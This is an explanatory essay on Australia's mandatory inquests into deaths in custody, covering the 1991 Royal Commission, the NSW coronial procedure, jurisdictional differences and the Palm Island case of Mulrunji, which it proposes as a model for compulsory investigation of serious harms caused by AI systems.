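# Australia's automatic inquests into deaths in custody as a model for investigating serious AI harms

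## Inquests, deaths in custody and AI harms

When a person dies in prison, in a police cell or during an arrest in Australia, the law generally requires a coroner, a judicial officer who investigates certain deaths, to hold a public inquest. An inquest is a hearing at which the coroner hears witnesses and examines documents, and it goes ahead whether or not the police, the prison or the government wants it. The requirement makes the coroner responsible for finding out what happened when the body that may be at fault holds the evidence. In most deaths in custody, the prison or police service employs the main witnesses, owns the camera footage and keeps the custody records.

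The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, because when a chatbot, driverless car or software agent does serious harm, the company that built or ran it usually has the only full record of what it did. Australia's inquests are a working example of compulsory inquiry under similar conditions, and several decades of experience show how such an inquiry can go wrong.

### How an inquest differs from a trial

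An inquest is inquisitorial, which means that the coroner directs the inquiry, decides which questions matter and can compel people to give evidence and hand over documents. It has no accused and no charge, unlike a criminal trial, where the prosecution tries to prove a charge against a named person, each side chooses its own evidence, and the judge or jury decides between them. At an inquest, a lawyer known as counsel assisting gathers and presents the evidence for the coroner. The family, the police and the prison authority can usually send their own lawyers to question the witnesses.

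At the end of an inquest, the coroner publishes findings on who died, when, where, how and why. The coroner may add recommendations for preventing similar deaths, though no one has to carry them out. Coroners do not decide guilt or civil liability.

This division of labour leaves a gap if the coroner stops too early. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Indigenous Deaths in Custody*, which surveyed inquests after a major national inquiry in 1991, describes four deaths that coroners did not investigate because they found enough evidence for a serious criminal charge against someone. The Commission regretted this because a criminal court does not examine an institution's procedures or recommend ways to prevent the next death. After a fatal police car chase at Batemans Bay in New South Wales, another coroner reached a similar view of the evidence but continued the inquest and made recommendations.

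For many deaths outside custody, the coroner can choose whether to hold an inquest. The legal journal Hearsay describes the case of M, a homeless 15-year-old who died in Sydney in 2003 in an accident in a stolen car. The driver was a young man who had been giving M somewhere to live. Police had investigated thoroughly, but M's mother still had concerns. The State Coroner refused to hold an inquest, and the dispute was still before the New South Wales Court of Appeal in 2011. When an inquest is mandatory, the family does not have to argue for one.

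### What counts as a death in custody

A death in custody can happen outside a cell. *Deaths in custody in Australia 2024–25*, the annual statistical report of the Australian Institute of Criminology (McAlister, Miles and Bricknell 2025), counts anyone who dies while under arrest or detained by police or prison officers. It also counts people who die while officers are trying to detain them, as in a shooting, siege or pursuit, and people who die while escaping. A prisoner who dies in hospital is counted if an injury or illness suffered in custody contributed to the death.

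The same statisticians leave out bystanders killed in a police chase, people who die during a search and rescue, and most people who die when police come to check on their welfare. Each state and territory has its own Coroners Act with its own definition, so a death may have to be reported to the coroner and still be left out of the national count. Seven deaths in 2024–25 were hard to classify, and the Institute excludes such cases from its figures until a coroner has made findings, which can take years.

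How a death is classified can decide whether anyone outside the police tests the police account. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes a death at Moama, in New South Wales, where a police sergeant was searching for a person he knew, saw that person, and soon afterwards found the body nearby. The place was remote and police were the only witnesses. The local coroner and the State Coroner thought the case did not warrant a full inquest, and no one cross-examined the witnesses at the hearing that was held. In Launceston, Tasmania, a coroner remarked that a police shooting of an Aboriginal person who was not under arrest was not really a death in custody.

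Both views are hard to reconcile with the reason for the duty. The 1991 inquiry argued that the public interest comes from the power officers exercise and the need to check that they used it reasonably. On that reasoning, it matters little whether the officers had completed the arrest.

### The Royal Commission and its recommendations on coroners

That inquiry was the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody. A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry with strong powers to compel evidence. The federal government set this one up in October 1987, under the judge James Muirhead, after growing public concern. According to a later summary by the consulting firm Deloitte, its task was to examine 99 deaths of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people between 1980 and 1989. The commissioners also had to examine how police, coroners and others had investigated those deaths.

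The earlier inquests were often held in public and before a judicial officer, but the commissioners concluded that many "did little more than formalise the conclusions of police investigators". They called the police investigations themselves perfunctory. Muirhead wrote in an interim report that if thorough investigation had been normal practice, Australia might arguably not have needed a royal commission.

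The dissatisfaction extended beyond Aboriginal deaths. Michael Hogan, of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre in Sydney, pointed to a series of controversial inquests over the previous decade and to a second royal commission, on deaths after "deep sleep" psychiatric treatment. In many of these cases, families, lawyers and members of parliament had campaigned against the original coronial investigation. Civil Liberties Australia's *Coronial inquests should be saving lives* quotes another complaint about the old system, that in the few cases where a coroner did pursue the reasons for a death, the issues often never reached the authority that could have acted on them.

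The final report came in April 1991 with 339 recommendations, of which numbers 6 to 40 deal with investigations after a death. Recommendation 11, which is central to the scheme, called for a law requiring a formal inquest into every death in custody, held in public unless there were compelling reasons against it, with a full record of the evidence.

Recommendation 12 asked for a broader inquest, with a legal duty to investigate the person's care, treatment and supervision before death as well as the cause and circumstances. A pathologist may correctly report that a prisoner died of heart disease without establishing whether the prisoner had asked for a doctor, whether anyone came, and whether the staff on duty knew what to look for. The older law could exclude such questions. After a woman died in a Brisbane police lockup in 1992, an investigator noted that Queensland's Coroners Act required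 the coroner to consider only criminal responsibility for the death, and no other matter that might have contributed to it.

Several other recommendations concern who investigates and how soon. The commissioners wanted a State Coroner, or another specially designated coroner, to be responsible for investigating all deaths in custody, so that someone would build up expertise. They wanted the coroner to be at least a magistrate, because in some places a justice of the peace with little legal knowledge had been doing the job. They wanted prisons and police to notify the coroner immediately, because they had found that a duty to do so "as soon as possible" led to significant delays. Later recommendations cover notifying families, providing an independent lawyer to assist the coroner, and using independent and experienced police investigators, who should examine the circumstances of the arrest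 as well as the death.

All governments supported the coronial recommendations, but practice changed slowly. Five years on, the Australian Human Rights Commission counted 136 breaches in the cases it surveyed. Of these, 29 were failures to inquire fully into care, treatment and supervision, and another 29 were for the lack of a State Coroner or equivalent. In twenty cases, coroners seemed not to have properly investigated issues that were plain from their own short summaries. In one South Australian case, someone accidentally destroyed the dead prisoner's records before the inquest.

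Western Australia passed a new Coroners Act in 1996, South Australia in 2003, Victoria in 2008 and New South Wales in 2009. Deloitte's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations of the Royal Commission*, which the federal government commissioned in 2017, credits these and similar Acts elsewhere with meeting much of what the commissioners asked for. It also notes that Victoria had not fully dealt with how officers are chosen to investigate a death, that the Australian Capital Territory had not required immediate notice to the coroner, and that South Australia had not fully met the recommendations on the powers of the lawyer assisting the coroner.

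The reliability of Deloitte's scoring is disputed. Drawing on inquest reports, Anthony, Jordan and colleagues (2021) argue in *30 years on* that the review's scope and method could misrepresent how much governments had done. The 1996 survey gives some support to their caution, since several governments had claimed full implementation of recommendations that coroners were breaching. A Coroners Act is good evidence that a legal duty exists but much weaker evidence that inquests are thorough.

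### Counts and rates

In 2025–26, 147 people died in prison or police custody in Australia, 39 of them Indigenous. Both numbers are the highest since records began in 1979–80, according to Australian Institute of Criminology figures reported in *More Indigenous people are dying in custody than ever before* (Brennan, 2026). The Institute counted 113 deaths the year before, including 33 of Indigenous people.

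A record number of deaths can reflect growth in the number of people in custody rather than a greater risk to each of them. In 1997–98, 78 people died in prison in Australia, a rate of 0.39 per 100 prisoners. In 2024–25, 90 people died, but the rate was 0.19 because there were far more prisoners. These figures imply that the prison population grew from about 20,000 to about 47,000.

The latest rise in deaths partly reflects a higher death rate. The Queenslander's *Racism claims as deaths in custody spike to record high* (2026) gives an overall prison death rate of 0.22 for 2025–26, up from 0.19 but still well below the peak of the late 1990s. The rate for Indigenous prisoners stayed at 0.15. Most of the increase in Indigenous deaths was in police custody, where deaths rose from six to 11. No one can say whether the rate there also rose, because Australia has no reliable count of how many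 people pass through police custody in a year.

The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. In 2024–25, Indigenous prisoners died at a lower rate than non-Indigenous prisoners (0.15 against 0.22 per 100 prisoners). But per 100,000 adults in the whole population, Indigenous people died in prison at about thirteen times the non-Indigenous rate (4.04 against 0.31). The comparisons differ because Australia now imprisons Indigenous people at more than 16 times the rate of others. According to the National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Review of the implementation of the Royal Commission*, the Royal Commission similarly concluded in 1991 that Indigenous people, once in custody, were no more likely to die there than anyone else.

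Such statistics can show where deaths are concentrated, but they cannot explain a particular death. They also depend on inquests, because the Institute takes its final data on the cause and manner of each death from coroners' findings.

### Serious AI incidents

A serious AI incident is, broadly, an event in which someone dies, is gravely injured or suffers comparable harm, and an AI system's behaviour may have contributed. Each law defines the term differently. An incident usually involves two organisations, the developer that trains the system and the deployer that puts it to use, such as a hospital, bank or government department. Sometimes one company is both. The basic evidence is in the logs, which record the system's inputs, outputs and actions.

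Logs may show what happened without showing why. Suppose an online pharmacy's chat assistant tells a customer to take a dangerous dose, and the customer dies. The developer may have trained the model on a faulty source, or in a way that rewarded confident answers over careful ones. The pharmacy may have written poor instructions for the assistant or connected it to an out-of-date leaflet. The customer may have forgotten to mention another medicine. Chance may also have played a part, because developers often have these systems choose their words partly at random, and the same question might have got a safe answer a minute later. Any of these causes, or several together, could have produced the same sentence on the customer's screen.

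The cause of an AI harm may be unclear even to experts with full access to the system, which would make an inquest difficult. A large model computes its answers using billions of numbers set during training, and researchers can trace that process only in part. A coroner can ask a prison officer why he did not call an ambulance and test his answer against other evidence. A model can also produce an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not match the process that led to the original output.

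An AI developer also controls the evidence more fully than a prison does. A coroner can order an autopsy without the prison's cooperation, but an outside investigator generally cannot examine a model that runs only on the developer's computers unless the developer gives access or the law compels it to. By the time anyone asks, the developer may have deleted the logs or replaced the version of the model that the customer used.

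## The legal duty, the coroner's powers and the findings

Australia has eight Coroners Acts, one for each state and mainland territory. The New South Wales Act shows most clearly how a case moves from the first report to the findings.

Suppose a man with diabetes is in a New South Wales prison awaiting trial. For two days he tells staff that he needs insulin. On the third morning an officer finds him dead in his cell. No one outside the prison yet knows what he asked for or who heard him.

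### How the duty arises

New South Wales' *Coroners Act 2009* creates the duty in two steps. Section 23 lists deaths that only a senior coroner, meaning the State Coroner or a deputy, may examine. They include deaths in police or other lawful custody, while escaping or trying to escape, and during or because of a police operation. The list also covers the deaths of inmates of prisons, youth detention centres and police lock-ups, even if they are temporarily elsewhere, such as in a hospital. Section 27 requires an inquest into every death on the list.

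Neither section mentions fault. The coroner needs only reasonable cause to suspect that the man died in one of the listed circumstances, not evidence that the prison neglected him. His death qualifies on the day it happens, before a pathologist has examined the body or anyone has asked about the insulin. If the duty depended on signs of wrongdoing, the prison could avoid an inquest by withholding the records that would reveal them. A developer with the only logs of an AI system could do the same if the law required evidence of fault before an investigation.

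New South Wales coroners dispense with an inquest in more than 97% of all cases, using their discretion over deaths that don't require one, according to *Coronial matters*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's guide for judges who act as coroners. Besides deaths in custody, an inquest is mandatory for suspected homicides and for deaths whose manner and cause remain unclear. The responsible minister or the State Coroner can order one in any other case.

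The duty has some exceptions. No inquest is necessary if another official inquiry into the death has taken or will take place outside the state. A criminal charge can also suspend an inquest, sometimes permanently.

The wording of the list can leave people out. In February 2003 an Indonesian fisherman died in immigration detention in the Northern Territory, whose Act did not then cover people in federal detention. The coroner chose to hold an inquest and recommended a change, which took effect in October 2004 (Walter, Bugeja and Spittal, 2012, *Factors predicting coroners' decisions to hold discretionary inquests*). New South Wales has a similar uncertainty. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Report on the Statutory Review of the Coroners Act 2009* (2023) recommended clarifying that section 23 covers deaths involving federal agencies.

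### From the first report to the hearing

Anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that such a death has occurred, and that no one has reported it, must tell the police or a coroner "as soon as possible". The Royal Commission had blamed the same phrase for delays. Western Australian law requires an immediate report, according to the online legal guide AustLII Communities. In New South Wales, the maximum fine for failing to report was $1,100 when parliament passed the Act.

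The coroner can act even if no one reports the death. The New South Wales Act also forbids doctors from signing ordinary death certificates for deaths in custody, so a prison doctor cannot use one to bypass the coroner.

Police usually prepare the first report, which summarises who the person was and how they seem to have died. They then investigate on the coroner's behalf, and the coroner can direct them to pursue particular lines of inquiry. For a death in custody, the Judicial Commission of NSW advises coroners to order a full brief of evidence, a file of statements, records and expert reports. In the remand prisoner's case, the brief should contain his medical file, the cell-call records, the camera footage and statements from the staff on each shift.

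Meanwhile, the coroner has the first right to the body and can direct a pathologist to examine it, using the least invasive procedure that will answer the question. If the family objects and the coroner decides to go ahead, the pathologist must wait at least 48 hours after the family receives notice, so that the family can apply to the Supreme Court. The coroner can also obtain blood or tissue taken before the death. The tests might show that the man died of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin, but they would not show why he had no insulin.

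The brief and the medical evidence can take months to arrive. The coroner and counsel assisting then draft a list of issues and witnesses and send it to everyone with a sufficient interest in the death, such as the family, the prison authority and any nurse who may face criticism. Victoria tries to start this planning much sooner, with a rule that the court should normally hold a first procedural hearing within 28 days of the report (Dell'Oro, 2020, *Coroners Court Directions Hearings now required within 28 days for mandatory inquest*).

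At the hearing, counsel assisting explains the issues, and the police officer in charge of the investigation usually gives evidence first. Relatives have a right to take part unless there are exceptional circumstances, while anyone else needs the coroner's permission. The coroner chooses the witnesses but must give reasons for refusing a participant's request to call one. Lawyers for the prison or a nurse can cross-examine witnesses to protect their clients' interests, but they cannot ask about whatever they like.

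The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, so the coroner can consider material that a criminal court might exclude. The hearing must still be fair, and anyone who faces criticism is entitled to see the evidence and respond to it. In simple cases a police advocate may act as counsel assisting, but if the conduct of police officers is in question, the Judicial Commission of NSW advises the coroner to ask for a lawyer from the Crown Solicitor's Office, the government's legal service.

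### Powers to obtain evidence, and where they stop

A New South Wales coroner can hold an inquest if the body is in the state or if the death or its cause occurred there. A death elsewhere can also qualify if, for example, the person normally lived in New South Wales. The power to investigate therefore covers a wider area than some of the powers to collect evidence.

To secure physical evidence, the coroner can issue a coronial investigation scene order, by telephone if necessary. It allows police or another named person to enter a place, keep others out and search it. They can open locked items, take photographs, seize possible evidence and remove floors or wall linings. The coroner need only consider that an investigation should take place there, but officers may use each power only where they reasonably suspect it is necessary to preserve evidence. Obstructing them carries up to two years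 in prison. The New South Wales Act gives no express power to enter premises outside the state.

The coroner can also demand documents by written notice before an inquest begins. Coroners regularly use these notices to get medical records, and can also use them to get the internal policies of prisons and police. They must withdraw a notice if a legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of legal advice, protects the document. An individual can refuse to hand over a document that may incriminate them, unless it concerns someone's medical care. Companies do not have this protection.

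This makes the power useful against corporate record-keepers, but a large company could easily afford the maximum fine for ignoring a notice, which is the same as for failing to report a death. Directors have more reason to comply, because any director who knowingly authorised the refusal would also commit the offence. The Act does not specify whether a notice binds someone outside New South Wales.

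Once an inquest is to be held, the coroner can issue a subpoena ordering someone to appear as a witness or produce documents. If a witness fails to appear, the coroner can issue an arrest warrant, but police can execute it only within the state. The State Coroner can ask the equivalent official in another state or territory for help obtaining evidence there. The Act has no similar arrangement with foreign countries. This rarely matters for a death in prison, because the staff and records are usually nearby, but it would matter a great deal if an AI developer were based overseas.

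Witnesses may object to answering a question if the answer could incriminate them. If the night nurse objects when counsel assisting asks about the insulin, the coroner first decides whether the objection is reasonable, which depends on whether the nurse faces a real risk of prosecution or a civil penalty. If the objection is reasonable, the nurse can choose to answer and receive a self-incrimination certificate. If the nurse still refuses, the coroner can compel an answer when the interests of justice require it, and must then provide the same certificate.

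The certificate prevents New South Wales courts and tribunals from using the answer against the nurse, except in a prosecution for giving false evidence. It also covers evidence that investigators find as a result of the answer. But the Judicial Commission of NSW points out that it does not bind courts elsewhere in Australia or overseas. The coroner cannot compel an answer that tends to show an offence under foreign law.

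This protection may make it hard for prosecutors to prove that their later evidence did not come from the compelled answer. Coroners therefore usually do not force someone to testify if they suspect that person of a crime that may have caused the death, even though the inquest may then lack its most important witness.

Coroners can also ban the publication of evidence if they think a ban is in the public interest, after considering matters such as open justice, national security and personal safety. Police and prison chiefs often seek these bans for evidence about their internal procedures, and the Judicial Commission of NSW advises coroners to ask for specific evidence of the harm that publication would cause. If the coroner finds that a death was self-inflicted, no one may publish a report of the proceedings without the coroner's permission. Both rules cover online publication, but the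 Act does not state whether they apply to publishers outside New South Wales.

### What the findings may say

The written findings must cover the cause and manner of death. The cause is the medical reason, which for the remand prisoner is ketoacidosis. The manner is how the death came about, so the coroner can ask whether the prisoner requested insulin, who knew and what they did.

The coroner can follow such questions only within limits. In a 2005 case, a court in the Australian Capital Territory warned that an inquest is not a wide-ranging inquiry, like a royal commission, that can pursue every possible link, however weak. A coroner could reasonably examine how the prison's clinic handled the man's insulin, but would find it much harder to justify a general study of prison health funding.

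Coroners decide facts on the civil standard of proof, meaning more likely than not. For grave matters they use the Briginshaw approach, named after a 1938 High Court divorce case. The standard does not change, but a coroner needs clearer and stronger evidence before accepting a serious allegation. The Judicial Commission of NSW applies this approach to findings of suicide, where the coroner should feel "comfortably satisfied", and to findings that a missing person is dead. The same reasoning would apply to a finding that the nurse deliberately ignored the prisoner's requests, because it could end the nurse's career.

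When the evidence is too weak to answer every question, the coroner can make an open finding, which settles what the evidence allows and leaves the rest undecided. If the prison's records were missing, for instance, the coroner might be able to determine the cause of death but not the manner. An open finding is honest but a poor outcome for the family, so the powers to preserve evidence matter a great deal in the first few days.

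The findings must not suggest that anyone has committed an offence. The coroner can find, for example, that a nurse did not give a man his insulin and that he would probably have lived if he had received it, but cannot call this manslaughter. An inquest is unsuitable for deciding guilt because it has looser rules of evidence than a criminal trial and can compel testimony.

### When there may have been a crime

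If police have charged someone with a serious offence that raises the question of who caused the death, the coroner can establish only that the death occurred, who died, and when and where. The coroner must then suspend the inquest until the criminal case, including any appeal, is over.

During an inquest, the coroner may also form the view that a jury could convict a known person of causing the death. The evidence must be capable of proving the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and there must be a reasonable prospect of conviction. In judging that prospect, the coroner counts only evidence that a criminal court would admit. The New South Wales Act, as passed in 2009, let the coroner either finish the inquest or suspend it at this point. The Judicial Commission of NSW now tells judges that they must suspend it.

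Before suspending an inquest, the coroner must let the suspected person argue against suspension. The coroner then sends the evidence to the Director of Public Prosecutions, the state's chief prosecutor, with a statement naming the person and the suspected offence. Under a 2023 protocol, the coroner should try to send the material within two months, and prosecutors should decide within six months of receiving it, unless they need more time.

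After the criminal case, the coroner may resume the inquest or dispense with it, so even a mandatory inquest can end without findings on how the person died. The Judicial Commission of NSW suggests that an inquest may still be worthwhile if there are wider questions, such as why agencies failed to prevent the death. An acquittal does not prevent an inquest, because an inquest does not put the accused on trial again.

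### Recommendations and the duty to reply

The coroner can make recommendations on any matter connected with the death, including public health and safety, or recommend that another body investigate a matter. The coroner must make them with the findings, because the case cannot be reopened later to add more. The Judicial Commission of NSW warns that vague or impractical recommendations are unlikely to work, and it advises coroners to find out first whether anyone has made similar ones. In the remand prisoner's case, a recommendation that a nurse assess every new inmate with diabetes within a fixed number of hours would be much easier to check than a call for better health care.

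New South Wales coroners have no legal power to demand a reply to their recommendations. Under a government instruction, the Premier's Memorandum 2009-12, ministers and public officials should acknowledge a recommendation within 21 days and report to the Attorney General within six months on what they are doing about it, with reasons if they reject it. The memorandum does not cover private companies, so the coroner can only ask them to respond by a reasonable date.

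The government kept to this timetable after the inquest into the deaths at the Westfield Bondi Junction shopping centre in April 2024. The coroner delivered findings on 5 February 2026 with 23 recommendations, 12 of which related to the state government (The Lismore App, *NSW Government to consider recommendations from Bondi Junction inquest*, 2026). Exactly six months later, the NSW Government (2026) accepted every recommendation directed to it, though this was only a promise to act.

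The State Coroner must also send the government a yearly summary of deaths in custody and in police operations, which goes to parliament. The Coroners Court of NSW's *Deaths in Custody / Police Operations Report 2023* (2024) includes a section on recommendations and responses, so outsiders have some way to follow them up.

### Differences between the eight jurisdictions

Deaths in custody must be reported to a coroner in all eight Australian jurisdictions, according to a table in MDA National's guide for doctors, *Coronial reports and death certification*. The rules on what happens after a death is reported vary more.

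| Jurisdiction | Deaths that require an inquest | Main exception or condition | Separate duty to examine care | Response to recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Custody, escape, police operation | Official inquiry outside the state; criminal charge suspends the inquest | No, but care can be part of the manner of death | Six months for government, under a memorandum |
| Victoria | Custody or care | Natural causes | No | Three months for public bodies, under the Act |
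| Queensland | Custody, escape, avoiding arrest, police operation | Someone faces a charge over causing the death | No | No deadline in the Act |
| South Australia | Custody | Inquest waits for any criminal case | No | Minister reports to parliament after six months, under the Act |
| Western Australia | Custody or care; deaths that police may have caused | Inquest waits for any criminal case | Yes | No deadline in the Act |
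| Tasmania | Custody or care, escape, attempted detention | Coroner may decide that oral evidence is unnecessary | Yes | No deadline in the Act |
| Northern Territory | Custody or care; injuries suffered in custody | No exception for natural causes | Yes | Three months for agencies and police, under the Act |
| Australian Capital Territory | Custody | Coroner must first try to notify the family | Yes, if care contributed to the death | Three months for the custodial agency, under the Act |

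Victoria's exception could mean that the remand prisoner's death gets no inquest. A death in custody there does not require one if the coroner considers that it was due to natural causes (Coroners Court of Victoria, 2019). Diabetes is a natural disease, so a coroner who classified the death as natural could decide against a public hearing, even though the dispute is about the prisoner's treatment. The coroner would make that decision before anyone had questioned the staff in public.

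The NSW Department of Communities and Justice proposed a narrower exception when it recommended mandatory inquests for people who die in involuntary mental health detention. The coroner could skip the inquest only if the death was natural and no problem with care or treatment had contributed to it. This test is better, but the coroner would still have to rely on untested documents to apply it.

Queensland's main exception is for criminal cases. According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026), the coroner must hold an inquest into a death in prison unless someone faces a charge that raises the question of whether they caused the death. The Australian Human Rights Commission had objected to leaving such deaths to the criminal courts alone.

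In Tasmania the inquest is still mandatory, but the coroner can hold it without oral evidence if they decide that such evidence is unnecessary. Thirrili's *Inquests into a death* (2025), a fact sheet for families, describes this as a "hand-up" inquest. It may spare a family a painful hearing when nobody disputes the facts. But nobody cross-examines the witnesses, so a mandatory inquest does not guarantee a public test of the official account.

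The Australian Capital Territory's rules are closer to what the Royal Commission wanted. AustLII Communities' *Coronial Inquests, Autopsies and the law* explains that the coroner must make findings on the quality of care, treatment and supervision if these contributed to the death. The body that held the person must then respond to the responsible minister within three months. This deadline is more secure than the one in New South Wales, which is set by a memorandum that the government can withdraw without asking parliament.

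Some Acts also apply the duty outside custody. Tasmania has required inquests into many workplace deaths since December 2005. The Queensland Government's *Coroners (Mining and Resources Coroner) Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), which became law in October 2025, created a special coroner who must hold an inquest into every reportable death related to mining, including accidental deaths at mines, quarries and some petroleum and gas sites. Because such a duty does not depend on the state having detained anyone, it is a closer precedent than the prison inquest for a law that would cover deaths linked to AI systems, most of which private companies run.

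### Challenging an inquest in court

Families, officials and others can ask the New South Wales Supreme Court to cancel an inquest and order a new one. The court can do so if it is necessary or desirable in the interests of justice but, unlike in an ordinary appeal, it does not replace the coroner's findings with its own. The New South Wales Act lists fraud, rejected evidence, irregular proceedings, insufficient inquiry, new evidence and "any other reason" as possible grounds. For example, the remand prisoner's family could argue that the inquiry was insufficient if the coroner had never obtained the cell-call records.

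If there is new evidence, a police officer, or anyone who had permission to take part in the first inquest, can apply to the State Coroner for a fresh inquest instead of going to the Supreme Court. The State Coroner must arrange one if the evidence makes it necessary or desirable in the interests of justice.

People can also challenge the lack of an inquest. In New South Wales, the Supreme Court can order one. In Queensland, families can ask the State Coroner or the District Court to review a coroner's refusal to hold one (Queensland Law Handbook, 2025).

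The dispute may even be about whether the coroner has a case to investigate. In *Farrar v Coroners Court of Victoria* (2022), Douglas Farrar challenged a coroner's decision that the death of his 85-year-old mother, Audrey, in an aged care home was not reportable. He represented himself in the Victorian Court of Appeal.

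## Palm Island and the reliance on police investigators

No one disputed that Queensland had a duty to hold an inquest when Mulrunji, an Aboriginal man also known as Cameron Doomadgee, died in a police cell on Palm Island on 19 November 2004. Coroners held long hearings, compelled the main police witness to testify and published detailed findings. But five and a half years after he died, it was still unclear whether his death was an accident, partly because of how police had gathered the first evidence.

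### The arrest and the death

Mulrunji was 36 and lived on the island, off the coast near Townsville, with his partner, Tracey Twaddle. *Inquest into the death of Mulrunji* (Clements, 2006), which contains the first coroner's findings, describes him as a fit man who fished and hunted and whom police had never arrested on the island. That morning Senior Sergeant Christopher Hurley, the officer in charge, was arresting someone else. Mulrunji, who was drunk, asked an Aboriginal police liaison officer why he was helping to lock up his own people. Mulrunji walked away, then turned and swore at the police. Hurley drove after him and arrested him for public nuisance.

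Mulrunji hit Hurley in the jaw behind the police station. The two men struggled and fell through the doorway onto a concrete floor. Mulrunji then stopped resisting, and Hurley and Sergeant Michael Leafe dragged him to a cell. He died there at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after his arrest. He had four broken ribs, and his liver was torn almost in two.

The doctors agreed that a severe crushing force to the upper abdomen had caused the injury, and thought a side-by-side fall was unlikely to have done it. Hurley might have landed on Mulrunji with a knee or elbow, possibly by accident, or deliberately driven a knee into him after the fall. Neither coroner refers to any footage of the fall, so deciding between these explanations depended mostly on what a few witnesses had seen and heard in a few seconds.

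### The first investigation

The State Coroner's guidelines called for the police homicide group to investigate. Instead, Detective Inspector Warren Webber, who coordinated criminal investigations in the Townsville region, appointed Detective Senior Sergeant Raymond Kitching, a Townsville detective who knew Hurley. Detective Sergeant Darren Robinson, who headed Palm Island's detective branch and was Hurley's friend, assisted Kitching. Earlier that year, Robinson had investigated and dismissed as fictitious a woman's complaint that Hurley had driven over her foot. Clements called that investigation "completely unsatisfactory".

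The Crime and Misconduct Commission, then the state's independent police watchdog, reconstructed what happened next in its *CMC Review of the Queensland Police Service's Palm Island Review* (2010). Hurley helped drive the investigators from the airport to the station, and that night Webber, Kitching and Robinson ate at his house. The next day he drove investigators to the place where he had arrested Mulrunji, and neither Webber nor Kitching recorded what he told them there. Police had sent Mulrunji's relatives away from the station without telling them that he was dead. The relatives learned of his death about four hours after police discovered it.

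Hurley had discussed the events with Leafe and the liaison officer before the investigators arrived. On the second morning Roy Bramwell, who had been waiting inside the station during the struggle, told detectives he had seen Hurley punch Mulrunji after the fall. Bramwell repeated this in a filmed re-enactment. About an hour later Hurley gave his own re-enactment and described for the first time pulling repeatedly at Mulrunji's shirt, a movement much like the one Bramwell had shown. Leafe's account changed in the same way.

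Hine, the coroner who later reopened the inquest, concluded in *Inquest into the death of Mulrunji* (2010) that the police had orchestrated this change. Hurley denied that anyone had told him about Bramwell's allegation.

Investigators also failed to ask obvious questions. The liaison officer said he had not watched what happened after the fall because "if I see something I might get into trouble myself". The senior officers interviewing him did not ask what he meant.

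On 22 November Kitching sent the coroner's office the official police report of the death, which also guides the pathologist. He left out Bramwell's allegation and that of another witness, Penny Sibley, who said she had seen Hurley hit Mulrunji outside the station. He did include a second-hand story that Mulrunji had drunk bleach. The first autopsy took place the next day, and the Crime and Misconduct Commission found nothing in the pathologist's record to suggest that Kitching had mentioned the alleged assault in person.

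After the autopsy revealed the injuries, the Police Commissioner asked the watchdog to take over, which it did on 24 November. Two days later, after residents heard the autopsy results, rioters burned down the police station.

The investigators blamed the island's remoteness for much of this. Webber and Kitching said transport was scarce and that Kitching had already recorded Hurley's account before they ate with him. The Crime and Misconduct Commission accepted that Kitching's appointment was reasonable but thought Robinson should have had no part in the case. It also noted that the officers could have eaten elsewhere. The police manual already required an impartial investigation and told officers to keep witnesses' accounts separate, so better rules alone would probably not have helped.

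The police service then reviewed its own investigation. Two officers spent nearly two years on the review and recommended no disciplinary proceedings against the investigators. The Crime and Misconduct Commission found that the reviewers had accepted explanations without testing them and had suggested excuses that the investigators had not offered. It recommended that the police consider disciplinary proceedings against four of the investigators and both reviewers. The reviewers objected that the commission had not asked them any questions or let them do further work.

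### From the first findings to the acquittal

The State Coroner, Michael Barnes, stood down from the inquest to avoid a perception of bias, and his deputy, Christine Clements, took over. She compelled Hurley to testify, so prosecutors could not use his answers against him except in a perjury case.

Hurley had always told investigators that he fell beside Mulrunji. At the inquest he said that, given the medical evidence, he must have landed on him. Clements did not believe the new version. In September 2006 she found that Hurley had fallen beside Mulrunji, lost his temper and hit him several times while he was on the floor, and that these blows caused the fatal injuries. The finding relied heavily on Bramwell, who could see Hurley's elbow moving but only Mulrunji's feet and part of his legs.

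The state's Attorney-General referred the case to the Director of Public Prosecutions, Leanne Clare, on the same day. In December Clare announced that she would not charge Hurley, and the NZ Herald reported that she considered the death a "terrible accident". Australia told the UN Human Rights Council that she had pursued further evidence and concluded that it could not prove Hurley criminally responsible. The Crime and Misconduct Commission (2006) announced that the evidence would not be enough for a disciplinary tribunal either.

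Clare and Clements could reach different conclusions without either making a legal error, because a prosecution has to meet the stricter criminal standard with admissible evidence. The government still sought another opinion, and formally retained Sir Laurence Street, a former Chief Justice of New South Wales, on 5 January 2007, according to a Queensland Government (2007) statement. After receiving his advice, a new Attorney-General, Kerry Shine, began prosecuting Hurley for manslaughter and assault the following month. A Townsville jury acquitted Hurley of both charges in June.

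The verdict settled Hurley's criminal liability on those charges but did not explain how Mulrunji died, because juries do not give reasons and the prosecution, not the defence, had to prove its version. Police witnesses' loyalties had also affected the trial. Leafe and Constable Kristopher Steadman, who had seen part of the fall from outside, later told Hine that they had willingly helped the defence but had needed an order from the Police Commissioner to attend meetings with prosecutors. Both conceded that they had never helped a defence before and had helped this one because the accused was a police officer. Leafe also admitted withholding potentially important information from the prosecution.

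### The reopened inquest

The District Court set aside the finding against Hurley in December 2008, according to the case history published by Queensland Judgments. In June 2009 the Court of Appeal criticised the District Court's reasoning but agreed that the evidence could not reasonably support a finding that punches had caused the fatal injuries. The judges did not decide what had caused them. They kept the findings on the time, place and medical cause of death and ordered a different coroner to reconsider how Mulrunji died.

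That coroner was Brian Hine, Queensland's Deputy Chief Magistrate, who reported in May 2010. He found that Hurley had fallen on top of Mulrunji and had lied about it. Clements had accepted Hurley's statement that he fell to one side. Hine also found that Hurley had punched Mulrunji three times in the face after the fall, which Hurley denied. But he could not tell whether the fatal force came from the fall itself or from Hurley deliberately driving a knee into Mulrunji a few seconds later. Hurley might have lied because he had used his knee in this way, or because he feared how the community would react to the death. Hine therefore made an open finding.

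By then, later investigators had repaired some of the early damage. A second autopsy, with more pathologists present, confirmed the cause of death and found bruising beneath the skin. But the witnesses had already talked to one another, and nobody could recover what they would have said before that.

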